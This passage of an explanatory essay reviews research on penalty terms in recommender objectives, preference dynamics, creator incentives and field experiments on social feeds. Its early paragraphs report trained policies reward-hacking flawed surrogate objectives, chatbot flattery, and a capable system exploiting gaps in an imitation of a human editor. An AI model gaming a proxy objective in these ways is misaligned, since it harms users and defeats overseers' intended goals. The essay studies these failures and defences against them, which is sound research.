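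A score like X's can't reach such extremes, because it is a weighted sum of probabilities, but a limited score can still lead to a harmful feed. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study an objective that is right about almost everything the reference produces but wrong about a few rare things. If 0.1 per cent of the reference feed is harmful and the objective scores it 1 point too high relative to the rest, spot checks will rarely catch the mistake. The best policy under a KL penalty follows the same exponential formula as Kuaishou's two-stage system, with the reference feed in place of the first-stage policy. Under that policy, 13 per cent of the feed is harmful at λ = 0.2 and 96 per cent is harmful at λ = 0.1.

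With chi-squared in place of KL, the same change in λ would raise the harmful share from 0.35 to 0.6 per cent. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights. Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest correcting the objective instead. They have experts check the outputs that training is likely to favour, rather than typical ones, and correct their scores before training starts. This reduced the problem in tests on medical notes and on flattery by a chatbot.

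Raising λ, the penalty weight, also has a drawback. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of language-model training, found that an extremely high weight penalises good and bad departures from the reference alike. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a KL penalty weak enough to allow real improvement may pull a policy back only after it has drifted a long way.

*ARMOR* also points out that the usual KL penalty discourages a policy from doing what the reference rarely does, but hardly discourages it from dropping what the reference did. If 1 per cent of a user's feed was chess and the new policy removes it, KL and chi-squared each rise by only about 0.01, even if chess was the reason she opened the app. Swapping the two policies in the KL formula would fix this, because the penalty becomes infinite when an item disappears completely.

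Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with the chi-squared method still visited situations that the reference never reached, where the method's guarantee doesn't apply. Longer training of the network that compares situations reduced these visits. They also trained the policy to do well on the worst objective that has an assumed correlation r with the flawed one, instead of on the flawed objective itself. This improved worst-case results, but it still requires a guess at r. In their formula the penalty has a relative weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 if r is 0.9 and 3.2 if r is 0.3.

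All these methods assume that engineers can compare the new policy with the real reference. If the trusted behaviour is a human editor's, they may have only a model that imitates the editor. An editor might never recommend a fake cancer cure, while the imitation gives that recommendation a small probability because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can have a very small KL divergence from the imitation and an infinite KL divergence from the editor. A capable system can exploit the small probabilities that the imitation gives to recommendations the editor would never make.

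### Which reference to trust

Initial preferences are the easiest reference to explain and probably the worst to enforce for long. Someone who joined at 14 to watch pranks would, at 24, still have their feed penalised for showing anything a 14-year-old would find dull. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this lock-in, and they show that the same reference can also cause change instead of preventing it. In their example, Derek longs to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to loathe it.

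A platform that starts measuring users' initial preferences today will record tastes that its earlier feeds have already shaped. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues suggested using a user's later choices to estimate what he wanted when he joined, and then simulating a different history from that point. This is sensible, but the estimate will be poor for someone who joined twelve years ago.

A random feed allows for people changing, but it doesn't show how they would live without the app. Someone watching videos in bed might otherwise be asleep, not watching random videos. A random feed also depends on what creators upload. If a third of the catalogue is about losing weight, about a third of the random feed will be too, and a recommender that makes users anxious about their bodies may stay close to the reference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes the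 same weakness in references based on doing nothing, where the system isn't penalized for harm that would have happened anyway. Some people also want a feed to change them. A user who asks for help learning to enjoy opera doesn't want the recommender to leave her tastes as they would have been.

Farquhar and colleagues use a reference differently. They score each recommendation as if the user's preferences had developed under a default action, so the system gains nothing by changing them. This is close to training on only the third row of the simulated test. It removes the incentive to manipulate people, but a feed can still change their preferences by accident, so the method is safe only if those preferences are stable enough to withstand such effects. An adult's politics may be that stable, but a teenager's view of her own body may be less so.

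A stricter designer could forbid any influence on preferences beyond what would happen without the system. In most of the 2024 paper's examples, only doing nothing satisfied this rule. The paper also proposes allowing influence when every version of the user, before and after the influence, would prefer it to having no system. That would permit the opera lessons if she is glad of them at every stage, but it also often leaves inaction as the only option.

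An existing policy avoids these problems of imagination because engineers can observe what it does. But Laidlaw and colleagues guarantee only that the new policy is no worse than the old one, and only when their formula gives a positive result. If last year's feed kept the man awake until two, a new feed that does the same has not departed from the reference. Updating the reference with every release makes matters worse because small permitted changes add up. If each quarterly release may lengthen late-night viewing by 5 per cent over the one before, viewing can grow by 22 per cent in a year. Engineers should therefore keep one reference fixed for several years, and choose it from a period or a group of users for which they have evidence that people slept. Auditors face a similar choice when they pick a baseline feed.

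## When users and creators respond to the new objective

Users and creators can respond to a regularisation term, even when its reference is well chosen. Users who can't find something in the feed may look for it elsewhere, and what they watch changes what they want next. Creators notice which videos the new ranking favours and make more like them. A term that looks right for today's users and catalogue may therefore do nothing, or do harm, once both have changed.

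### A penalty that changes nothing

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that never recommends harmful items. Users can still find these items elsewhere, as when they read fake news on sites that a social network refuses to link to. At each step the platform shows a few safe items. The user either clicks one or ignores them all and picks from everything available, including the harmful items.

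Every item has a score for how attractive the user finds it. If s is the total score of the recommended items, then P(click) = s/(s + c), where a higher c means that the user ignores recommendations more often. A user who ignores them picks each available item with a probability proportional to its score. If harmful items have a share h of the total score of everything available, then

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

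A designer who wants to protect the user might choose the policy that maximises P(click) − λP(harm). Substituting the formula for harm gives

P(click) − λP(harm) = (1 + λh) × P(click) − λh

If the user's tastes are fixed, h is the same whatever the platform recommends. The objective is then a positive constant times the click probability, minus another constant, so the policy that gets the most clicks is best for every λ. That policy is the ordinary "top-k" ranking, which shows the k items with the highest scores.

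Suppose a platform can show a user either item A, which has an 80 per cent chance of a click and a 2 per cent chance of harm, or item B, which has a 60 per cent chance of a click and a 4 per cent chance of harm. Each item's score is its click probability minus λ times its harm probability. At λ = 0, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. At λ = 100, A scores −1.2 and B scores −3.4. A scores higher in both cases, so raising λ from 0 to 100 would not change the feed.

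The mathematics is correct, because in this model the most clickable safe feed is also the least harmful one. But the result depends on the harm coming from outside the platform. If the platform could recommend harmful items itself, the penalty would push them down the ranking. The user in the model also always picks something instead of putting the phone down. The man watching videos in bed would otherwise sleep, so holding his attention doesn't protect him.

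### When tastes follow choices

Chee and colleagues then let tastes move towards whatever the user selects. Tastes and items are again lists of numbers, and an item's score rises with their dot product. After each choice, on average,

new tastes = β × original tastes + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current tastes

where α is the pull of the chosen item and β is the pull of the tastes the user started with. Safe recommendations can now change h, because they can make harmful items elsewhere more or less attractive.

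A user interested in fitness might be shown two safe videos, one about strict dieting and one about climbing. The diet video breaks no rule, but it resembles pro-anorexia videos on other sites. If she keeps watching diet videos, her tastes also move towards the harmful ones, while watching climbing videos moves her tastes away from them.

If the platform keeps the same policy, a user's tastes may settle at a stationary point, which is a weighted average of her original tastes and the items she chooses. With the values from Chee and colleagues' experiments (α = 0.5 for safe items and β = 0.15), if she chose only safe items, her tastes would end up 23 per cent her original ones and 77 per cent the average of what she had watched.

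What she chooses also depends on her tastes, so finding the stationary point means solving an equation of the form u = F(π, u), with her tastes u on both sides. A computer can start with a guess for u, work out what she would choose, calculate the resulting average, and use that as the next guess. Chee and colleagues prove that this converges to a single answer if the lists of numbers are small enough. The condition also limits the product of an item list's length and an original taste list's length. Shrinking the item lists and enlarging the original taste lists to match doesn't change that product, so engineers can't always meet the condition this way, although Chee and colleagues say they can. In their film test the product would have to be below about 0.0005, so users would have to start with almost no preference between films. The proof therefore almost certainly doesn't cover the test,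 although tastes did settle in every simulation.

### Optimising the feed and the tastes together

One obvious method, alternating optimisation, gives the same result however much the designer cares about harm. Engineers hold tastes fixed and find the best feed, then calculate where tastes would settle under that feed, and repeat until nothing changes. The result doesn't depend on λ because, with tastes held fixed, the best feed is always the top-k ranking.

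Alternating optimisation can go badly wrong. Suppose the diet video is very slightly more attractive than the climbing video at the start. The procedure recommends the diet video, her tastes settle near diets, the diet video becomes far more attractive than the climbing one, and the procedure stops. Suppose also that in the long run she would click either recommendation 80 per cent of the time. If her tastes have settled near diets, she picks something harmful about half the time when she ignores the recommendation, so the probability of harm is 10 per cent. If they have settled near climbing, it is almost zero. The objective is therefore lower by 0.1λ under the diet policy than under the climbing policy, which is 1 at λ = 10 and 100 at λ = 1,000. Chee and colleagues use an example like this to prove that the loss from alternating optimisation has no upper limit.

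Their alternative is a gradient method, which calculates how a small change in the policy would affect the objective, including its effect through tastes:

total effect = direct effect + change in settled tastes × effect of tastes on the objective

There is no direct formula for the settled tastes, but the equation u = F(π, u) determines how they change with the policy. If tastes were a single number, the change would be the immediate shift divided by 1 minus the feedback. Suppose showing more diet videos shifts a user's tastes by 0.2 at first, and each unit of shift adds another 0.5 through the user's later choices. The total shift is then 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The method repeatedly changes the policy in whichever direction improves the objective. It may stop at a policy that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall.

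Chee and colleagues tested the method on films. They estimated users' original tastes from real MovieLens ratings, and they counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. Everything the users did after that was simulated. Each of five genres had 100 films and 100 users, and λ was 100. These are the results for science fiction:

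| Policy | Clicks | Harm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 81.2% | 3.7% | −2.9 |
| Alternating optimisation | 74.2% | 5.5% | −4.8 |
| Top-k for original tastes | 74.9% | 5.4% | −4.6 |
| Random | 38.5% | 12.9% | −12.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 77 per cent compares the gradient method (−2.9) with random recommendations (−12.5). The gain over top-k ranking for users' original tastes was 37 per cent in science fiction and 17 to 31 per cent in the other genres. In fantasy, the gradient method was almost level with alternating optimisation. In science fiction, it reduced harm without losing clicks because it chose films that users would come to like and that had little in common with the "Severe" ones.

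The simulated users followed the same equations that the gradient method used to plan. The test therefore shows that the method works when engineers know how tastes change, but nobody checked whether real viewers' tastes change this way. Some people may resist being influenced. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. The gradient method's advantage also shrank as β rose, because users who are more attached to their original tastes are harder to influence.

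Another approach is to vary the penalty with the user's condition. *First, do no harm*, a 2026 paper on recommendations that could encourage suicide, uses a language model to assess content in advance, then sets each item's reward or penalty by a formula that depends on the user's vulnerability. This is sensible if a video is more dangerous to some people than to others, but the system has to infer vulnerability from the user's behaviour.

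### Rewarding engagement while penalising polarisation

Control theory is the engineering study of feedback, as in thermostats and autopilots. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies it to opinions with a simple model. A user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it a fraction α of the way towards the recommended view. To maximise engagement, the feed shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.98 and 0.02 after 30 recommendations.

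The platform can weaken this feedback by replacing some of its recommendations with random ones. In simulations with 100 users, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. The fall in engagement follows largely from the assumption that people engage with content they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that enrages them. They suggest choosing varied items that still suit the user, which should reduce engagement less than random ones do.

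Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, put engagement and several penalties into one objective. For one user and one topic, let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and let u now stand for the view the platform recommends. The platform tries to minimise the total over time of

cost = −e·x·u + p·x² + d·(x − x₀)² + b·u² + m·(u − x)²

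The first term rewards engagement, which is high when the recommendation and the opinion lean strongly in the same direction. The other terms penalise polarisation, departure from the opinion x₀ that the user would hold without the recommender, overexposure to strong recommendations, and recommendations far from the user's current view. When there is more than one user, another term penalises differences between what connected users see.

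The penalties are certain to outweigh the engagement reward if

p + d + m > (e + 2m)²/(4(b + m))

For example, if p + d = 1 and b = 1, the condition holds whenever e is below 2, whatever m is. Suppose instead that e is 3, and set m and x₀ to zero. An opinion of 1 with a recommendation of 1.5 gives an objective value of 1 − 4.5 + 2.25 = −1.25, while an opinion of 10 with a recommendation of 15 gives −125. Because the system minimises the objective, it now gains from extreme opinions, even though the objective penalises both polarisation and overexposure. The condition uses the square of the engagement weight, so when m is zero, doubling e requires the designer to quadruple the product of p + d and b to keep the same protection.

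Breaking the condition doesn't always cause trouble, but it removes the guarantee. Mariano and Frasca construct five examples of what can go wrong:

- A best policy exists, but under it an opinion grows without limit.
- There is no best policy, only an endless series of better ones. In their example, a user with an opinion of 1 drifts back to neutral at a rate ε, and the total cost is −1 + ε/2. Slower drift is always better, but if the drift stops completely, the cost jumps to 0.
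- Engagement exactly cancels the penalties. The platform can then do no better than recommend views more than twice as extreme as the user's own, and opinions grow without limit at no cost.
- Engineers can calculate the usual correction for users' original beliefs, but it doesn't stop the runaway. In a network of ten users, opinions on one topic settle while the average opinion on another keeps growing.
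- The usual correction doesn't exist, so engineers can't build a controller of the standard form.

These results are proofs about a model, with weights chosen to produce each failure. The model's platform knows everyone's opinions and social connections, and it can recommend arbitrarily extreme views. A real feed can only recommend existing posts, so opinions would be limited by the most extreme posts in the catalogue instead of growing forever, which would still be bad for users. Mariano and Frasca say that stability has to be a separate constraint if a designer can't keep the weights within the safe range.

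### Creators who invest in quality and tricks

Changing the ranking also changes what creators have an incentive to make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to be recommended. Each decides how much effort to put into quality and into tricks such as sensational headlines. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort and users dislike them. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept, and that item's creator receives a reward of 1.

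In one version of the model, engagement is quality plus tricks, and an item's value to the user is quality minus tricks plus 1. Users reject any item with negative value. A unit of quality costs the creator 1, and a unit of tricks costs less, for example 0.5. Creators add as many tricks as users will tolerate, but beyond the first unit, each extra unit of tricks requires another unit of quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and tricks cost something, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer. A well-researched video may therefore have a lurid title because users will tolerate the title for the sake of the research.

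With two creators, this example gives the following averages once neither creator can gain by changing strategy:

| Ranking | Cost of tricks | Quality of the recommended item | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The first two rows illustrate the surprising theorem that the quality of what users see falls when tricks take more effort. Creators have to put more effort into tricks to stay competitive, which leaves less for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to exploit them. But the last column shows that when tricks take no effort, creators make better items and then add enough tricks to cancel the entire benefit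 to users.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations serve users better than engagement ranking whenever users are alike and would get some value from an item made with no effort. Random recommendations give creators no reason to use tricks. With two types of user, either method can serve users better. They also prove that ranking by quality can bring more engagement than ranking by engagement when users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks, because creators who each target one small group have little to gain from investing in quality.

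Suppose the platform ranks by engagement − λ × tricks, and a unit of tricks costs a creator 0.5. If λ is 0.4, a unit of tricks still adds 0.6 to the score, so tricks raise the score more per unit of cost than quality does. Creators carry on as before, and users get the outcome in the second row of the table. Once λ passes 0.5, quality raises the score more per unit of cost, so creators give up tricks and users get the outcome in the last row. A company that tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 might conclude that the penalty doesn't work when it only needed to be a little higher. Real creators have different costs, so the change would probably be more gradual.

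This penalty works only if the platform can measure tricks. If a classifier detects capital letters in titles but not misleading thumbnails, creators will switch to misleading thumbnails. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), another model of creators' incentives, also assumes that platforms can observe quality. It acknowledges that real assessments are noisy and that the ranking itself influences them.

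*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) analyses how competition between creators also shifts the best strength for statistical regularisation. Tests on held-out data can't reveal this shift, because the data doesn't contain the items that creators will make in response to the new model.

### Dropping creators who make low-quality content

A platform can also set a minimum quality for exposure. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds that if an algorithm shows viewers everything in their favourite category regardless of quality, creators have no reason to make an effort and quality collapses. A minimum standard restores the incentive. Some viewers then see items that aren't worth their attention, but that attention encourages creators to make better items for viewers who value them more. A designer who wants each user to be better off would have to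 count those viewers' wasted attention as a drawback.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026) study creators who keep producing new items while the platform learns whom to recommend. They prove that two standard learning algorithms, versions of Hedge and EXP3, drive creators' effort towards zero over time. These algorithms make smaller adjustments as they collect data, so one good item has less effect on a creator's future recommendations. If doubling effort quadruples its cost, the upper bound on effort under Hedge falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so it falls to a tenth after 100 times as many rounds.

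Their remedy is to stop recommending any creator whose work ever falls below a threshold. Suppose there are ten creators, and each values a recommendation in the next round at 0.9 of one today. Staying on the platform gives each creator a one-in-ten chance of the next recommendation, which is worth 0.09 today. If effort q lowers a creator's payoff by q², creators will accept any threshold just below 0.3, since 0.3² = 0.09. Meeting a threshold of 0.4 would lower their payoff by 0.16 a round, and they might prefer to be dropped. Hu and colleagues prove that, with the right threshold, creators keep up their effort until the last round, when they have no future recommendations to lose.

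Effort alone doesn't guarantee that users get what they want. If every creator has to meet the same standard, they all compete for the same audience, and each gets too small a share to invest much. Hu and colleagues therefore also design an algorithm that sets different standards for different creators, so that one might specialise in chess and another in cooking. In a limiting case with at least as many creators as types of user, no algorithm can serve users better than this one.

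The proofs assume that the platform sees the quality of every item after each round, including items it didn't recommend, and that creators plan all their work at the start. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the remedy works when the platform learns only about the items it recommends.

Permanently removing creators after one bad item would be too harsh, because real classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of acceptable videos, and its mistakes were independent, this rule would remove 87 per cent of blameless creators within 100 uploads. Lowering a creator's ranking after several poor videos would be safer, though the proofs don't cover that penalty.

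### Evidence from real creators

Immorlica and colleagues checked one prediction of their model against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. The researchers used how angry a tweet's author seemed as a measure of tricks, and likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was essentially zero.

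This is weak support for the model. Likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that anger attracts likes, not that angry tweets are better. The survey also compared tweets from one period and didn't track what authors did after a change in ranking, so it can't show that creators respond as the theorems predict.

An ordinary platform test would probably also miss creators' response. When Kuaishou gave each of its new systems to 5 per cent of users for a day, creators had little reason to change their videos, because most of their audience still had the old ranking. To measure how creators respond, a platform would have to change the ranking for most of the audience of some creators, for example in one country or one language, and wait long enough for those creators to make something new.

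## What field experiments show

Most experiments on real feeds change only what some users see. They measure how those users respond to a new ranking, but creators have little reason to notice it. Some experiments add a term to an engagement score, some rank posts by something other than engagement, and others move one class of posts regardless of its score. Only the first kind tests regularisation directly, but the others still show whether a different order of posts helps anyone and how much it reduces use of the platform.

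### Early changes to platform objectives

Companies tried such changes long before outsiders could test them. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how early recommenders often ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Yahoo and Facebook responded by counting dwell time, the time a reader stays on a page before returning to the recommendations. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers on items that people had labelled as clickbait, and these worked better than hand-made measures alone.

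In 2012, YouTube changed its objective from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. The 2021 paper warns that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. It doesn't measure this effect, but compulsive viewing, like that of the man watching cliffhangers in bed, would raise watch time.

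In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it treated as a proxy for well-being. The change affected a huge number of people, but nobody had published the results by 2021. That year Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that specialists at several companies had found a negative relationship between sharing and quality, and that some found quality and engagement conflicted most in political and health content.

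Other changes had less to do with engagement. Spotify counted a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity, which protects musicians more than listeners. Twitter tested a classifier for "toxic" language as part of a measure of healthy conversation. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues note that such classifiers can misread posts in ways biased by race and gender, so a penalty on toxicity could hide posts by some of the people it was meant to protect.

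### Quality terms and long-term retention

Cunningham and colleagues' paper came out of a one-day workshop on signals other than engagement. The 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They debated propositions that the organisers had drafted beforehand, including one about "quality", meaning a score that doesn't depend on who is viewing the item, such as a score for being informative or for being spam. Participants generally believed that giving weight to many kinds of quality score significantly increases long-term retention, although it usually reduces engagement somewhat at first.

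Experiments at two companies support the use of these terms. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, including terms against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. Compared with other users, this group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month but was less active after two years. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

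These tests of an added term suggest that the engagement a platform gives up may come back. A company could miss this, because the experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, and at that point YouTube's change would probably have looked like a mistake. But higher retention doesn't prove that users are better off, since they may keep using a feed out of habit.

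Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The two-year Facebook result comes from a 2023 book and the YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a 2017 book. Cunningham and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for either. Much of the other Facebook evidence comes from leaked documents. The workshop's participants, many of whom build these systems, relied partly on experiments that their employers have never published.

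Even someone with a complete record of what users saw could draw the wrong conclusion about how quality affects engagement. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of posts with each combination of engagement (1 or 3) and quality (1 or 3), and shows only posts whose two scores add up to at least 4. The low-quality posts it shows all have engagement of 3, while the high-quality ones average 2. Quality seems to reduce engagement, although the two are unrelated in the full pool, because the platform hid the posts that scored 1 on both.

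Comparisons with chronological feeds have a similar problem, because the normal feed's ranking already includes quality terms. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Views of untrustworthy content rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. Using a chronological feed to protect users therefore sacrifices a lot of engagement, and it may remove protections they already had.

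### What users say they want to see

The workshop also discussed asking users about individual posts. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys in some way, and participants agreed that ranking posts partly by predicted survey answers can improve retention. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined how far such answers differ from engagement in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

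In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the tweets so that participants couldn't read them early. Participants then went through both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

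Both the comparison and the last question are needed. A user who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking, and comparing with the chronological set accounts for that. But he might like the angry tweets best among those from people he follows, in which case the engagement ranking would suit him, and the only way to find out is to ask him.

The engagement ranking selected more tweets that were emotional or hostile to the reader's political opponents, and readers said that these tweets made them feel worse about those opponents. Readers also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the increase in happiness, but they had expected the other three emotions to decrease because platforms want people to come back. Readers did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them, although randomised experiments at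 Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

The researchers built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but possibly more political content that users already agreed with. A regularisation term based on stated preferences might therefore need to be paired with one that promotes variety.

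No one scrolled through this third feed, so the audit can't show how it would affect people's moods or the time they spend on Twitter. The feed was also built from answers that users had already given. A platform would have to predict those answers for posts that nobody has rated. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers, which means the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers.

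### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Researchers can change a live feed without the platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, explains that the extension reads the posts the platform has sent and can then reorder or edit them. Researchers have little access to the other posts the platform considered, so they can move an angry post down but can't always find a calmer one to replace it.

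Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this method on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiment lasted ten days, and everyone's feed stayed unchanged for the first three. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some users in a group of 727, and added flagged posts for some users in a separate group of 529. The other users in each group kept their normal feeds for comparison.

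An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these effects:

| Measure | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using X (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
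| Sadness while using X (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All these changes in feeling were statistically significant, and the effect on warmth was similar for both parties. The researchers compare it to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But they took their final measurement the day after the experiment, so the warmth may not have lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then.

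Surprisingly, hiding nine-tenths of the flagged posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. People may react more strongly to additions, or the estimates may be imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Designers can't assume that doubling the reduction in hostile posts would double the benefit.

The effect on use is also uncertain. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, posts, likes or reshares. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported after the final version appeared that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Both accounts are consistent with a fall in use too small for the first analysis to detect. People reshared 0.46 per cent of posts with the cleaner feed and 0.74 per cent without it. A real difference of that size would matter to X,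 but in a group of 727 it could be chance.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a much larger trial on Facebook in 2020, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their political attitudes changed. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that such trials targeted the wrong thing. A like-minded source may post mostly holiday photographs, and an opponent's post may be an insult. If they are right, the choice of what to penalise matters more than the sample size.

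### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of this kind in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new ranking methods and tested three entries along with two methods of their own. They changed volunteers' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit simultaneously from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their normal feeds. The browser extension used in the test delayed every feed equally, including the unchanged ones, so that differences in loading speed wouldn't distort the comparison.

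The researchers combined people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it. The methods had these effects on the resulting measure of polarisation, in standard deviations:

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorts posts by signs of compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also subtracts points for insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
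| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post by the research team, acknowledges that this is a small change. It is also only just significant, and the study had ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and nothing had worked, chance would still produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. The result is believable because all five estimates are in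 the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size.

The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. That may be good for a country, but few users would ask for it. The volunteers also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering, for instance, whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Stray, Baker and colleagues suggest that the news may have been unpleasant, or that the new posts displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. The ranking that subtracted points for toxicity reduced polarisation without a significant drop in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five for a designer who wants to protect users.

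On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, 12 fewer on Reddit and 19 more on X. The claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" is therefore true only of X, and even there Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent. The increase on X counts against the assumption that a platform's current ranking already gets as much attention as it can.

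The experiment found a small increase in trust in other people, but no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. The volunteers did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, and the extension couldn't change the feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so the comparison is probably fair. But the results may not apply to people who would never keep such an extension.

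The researchers also had to revise their set of classifiers before using it. They dropped one for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. A company that used the nuance classifier in its ranking could have reported steady improvement in nuance when its users were mostly reading longer comments.

### Building the whole feed

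Bluesky, an open social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds rather than only rearrange the company's. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 election, with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans. Each person got one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another by time. The third ranked posts from extremely frequent posters lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversation more likely.

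Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how much other people disapproved of toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, users' reported experience got slightly worse. The two results are compatible, because the third feed reduced the reach of a few extreme posters, while several of the Challenge's methods added material from strangers. But the third feed combined three changes, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Bluesky's users also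 lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed themselves to imitate those on X and Meta's platforms.

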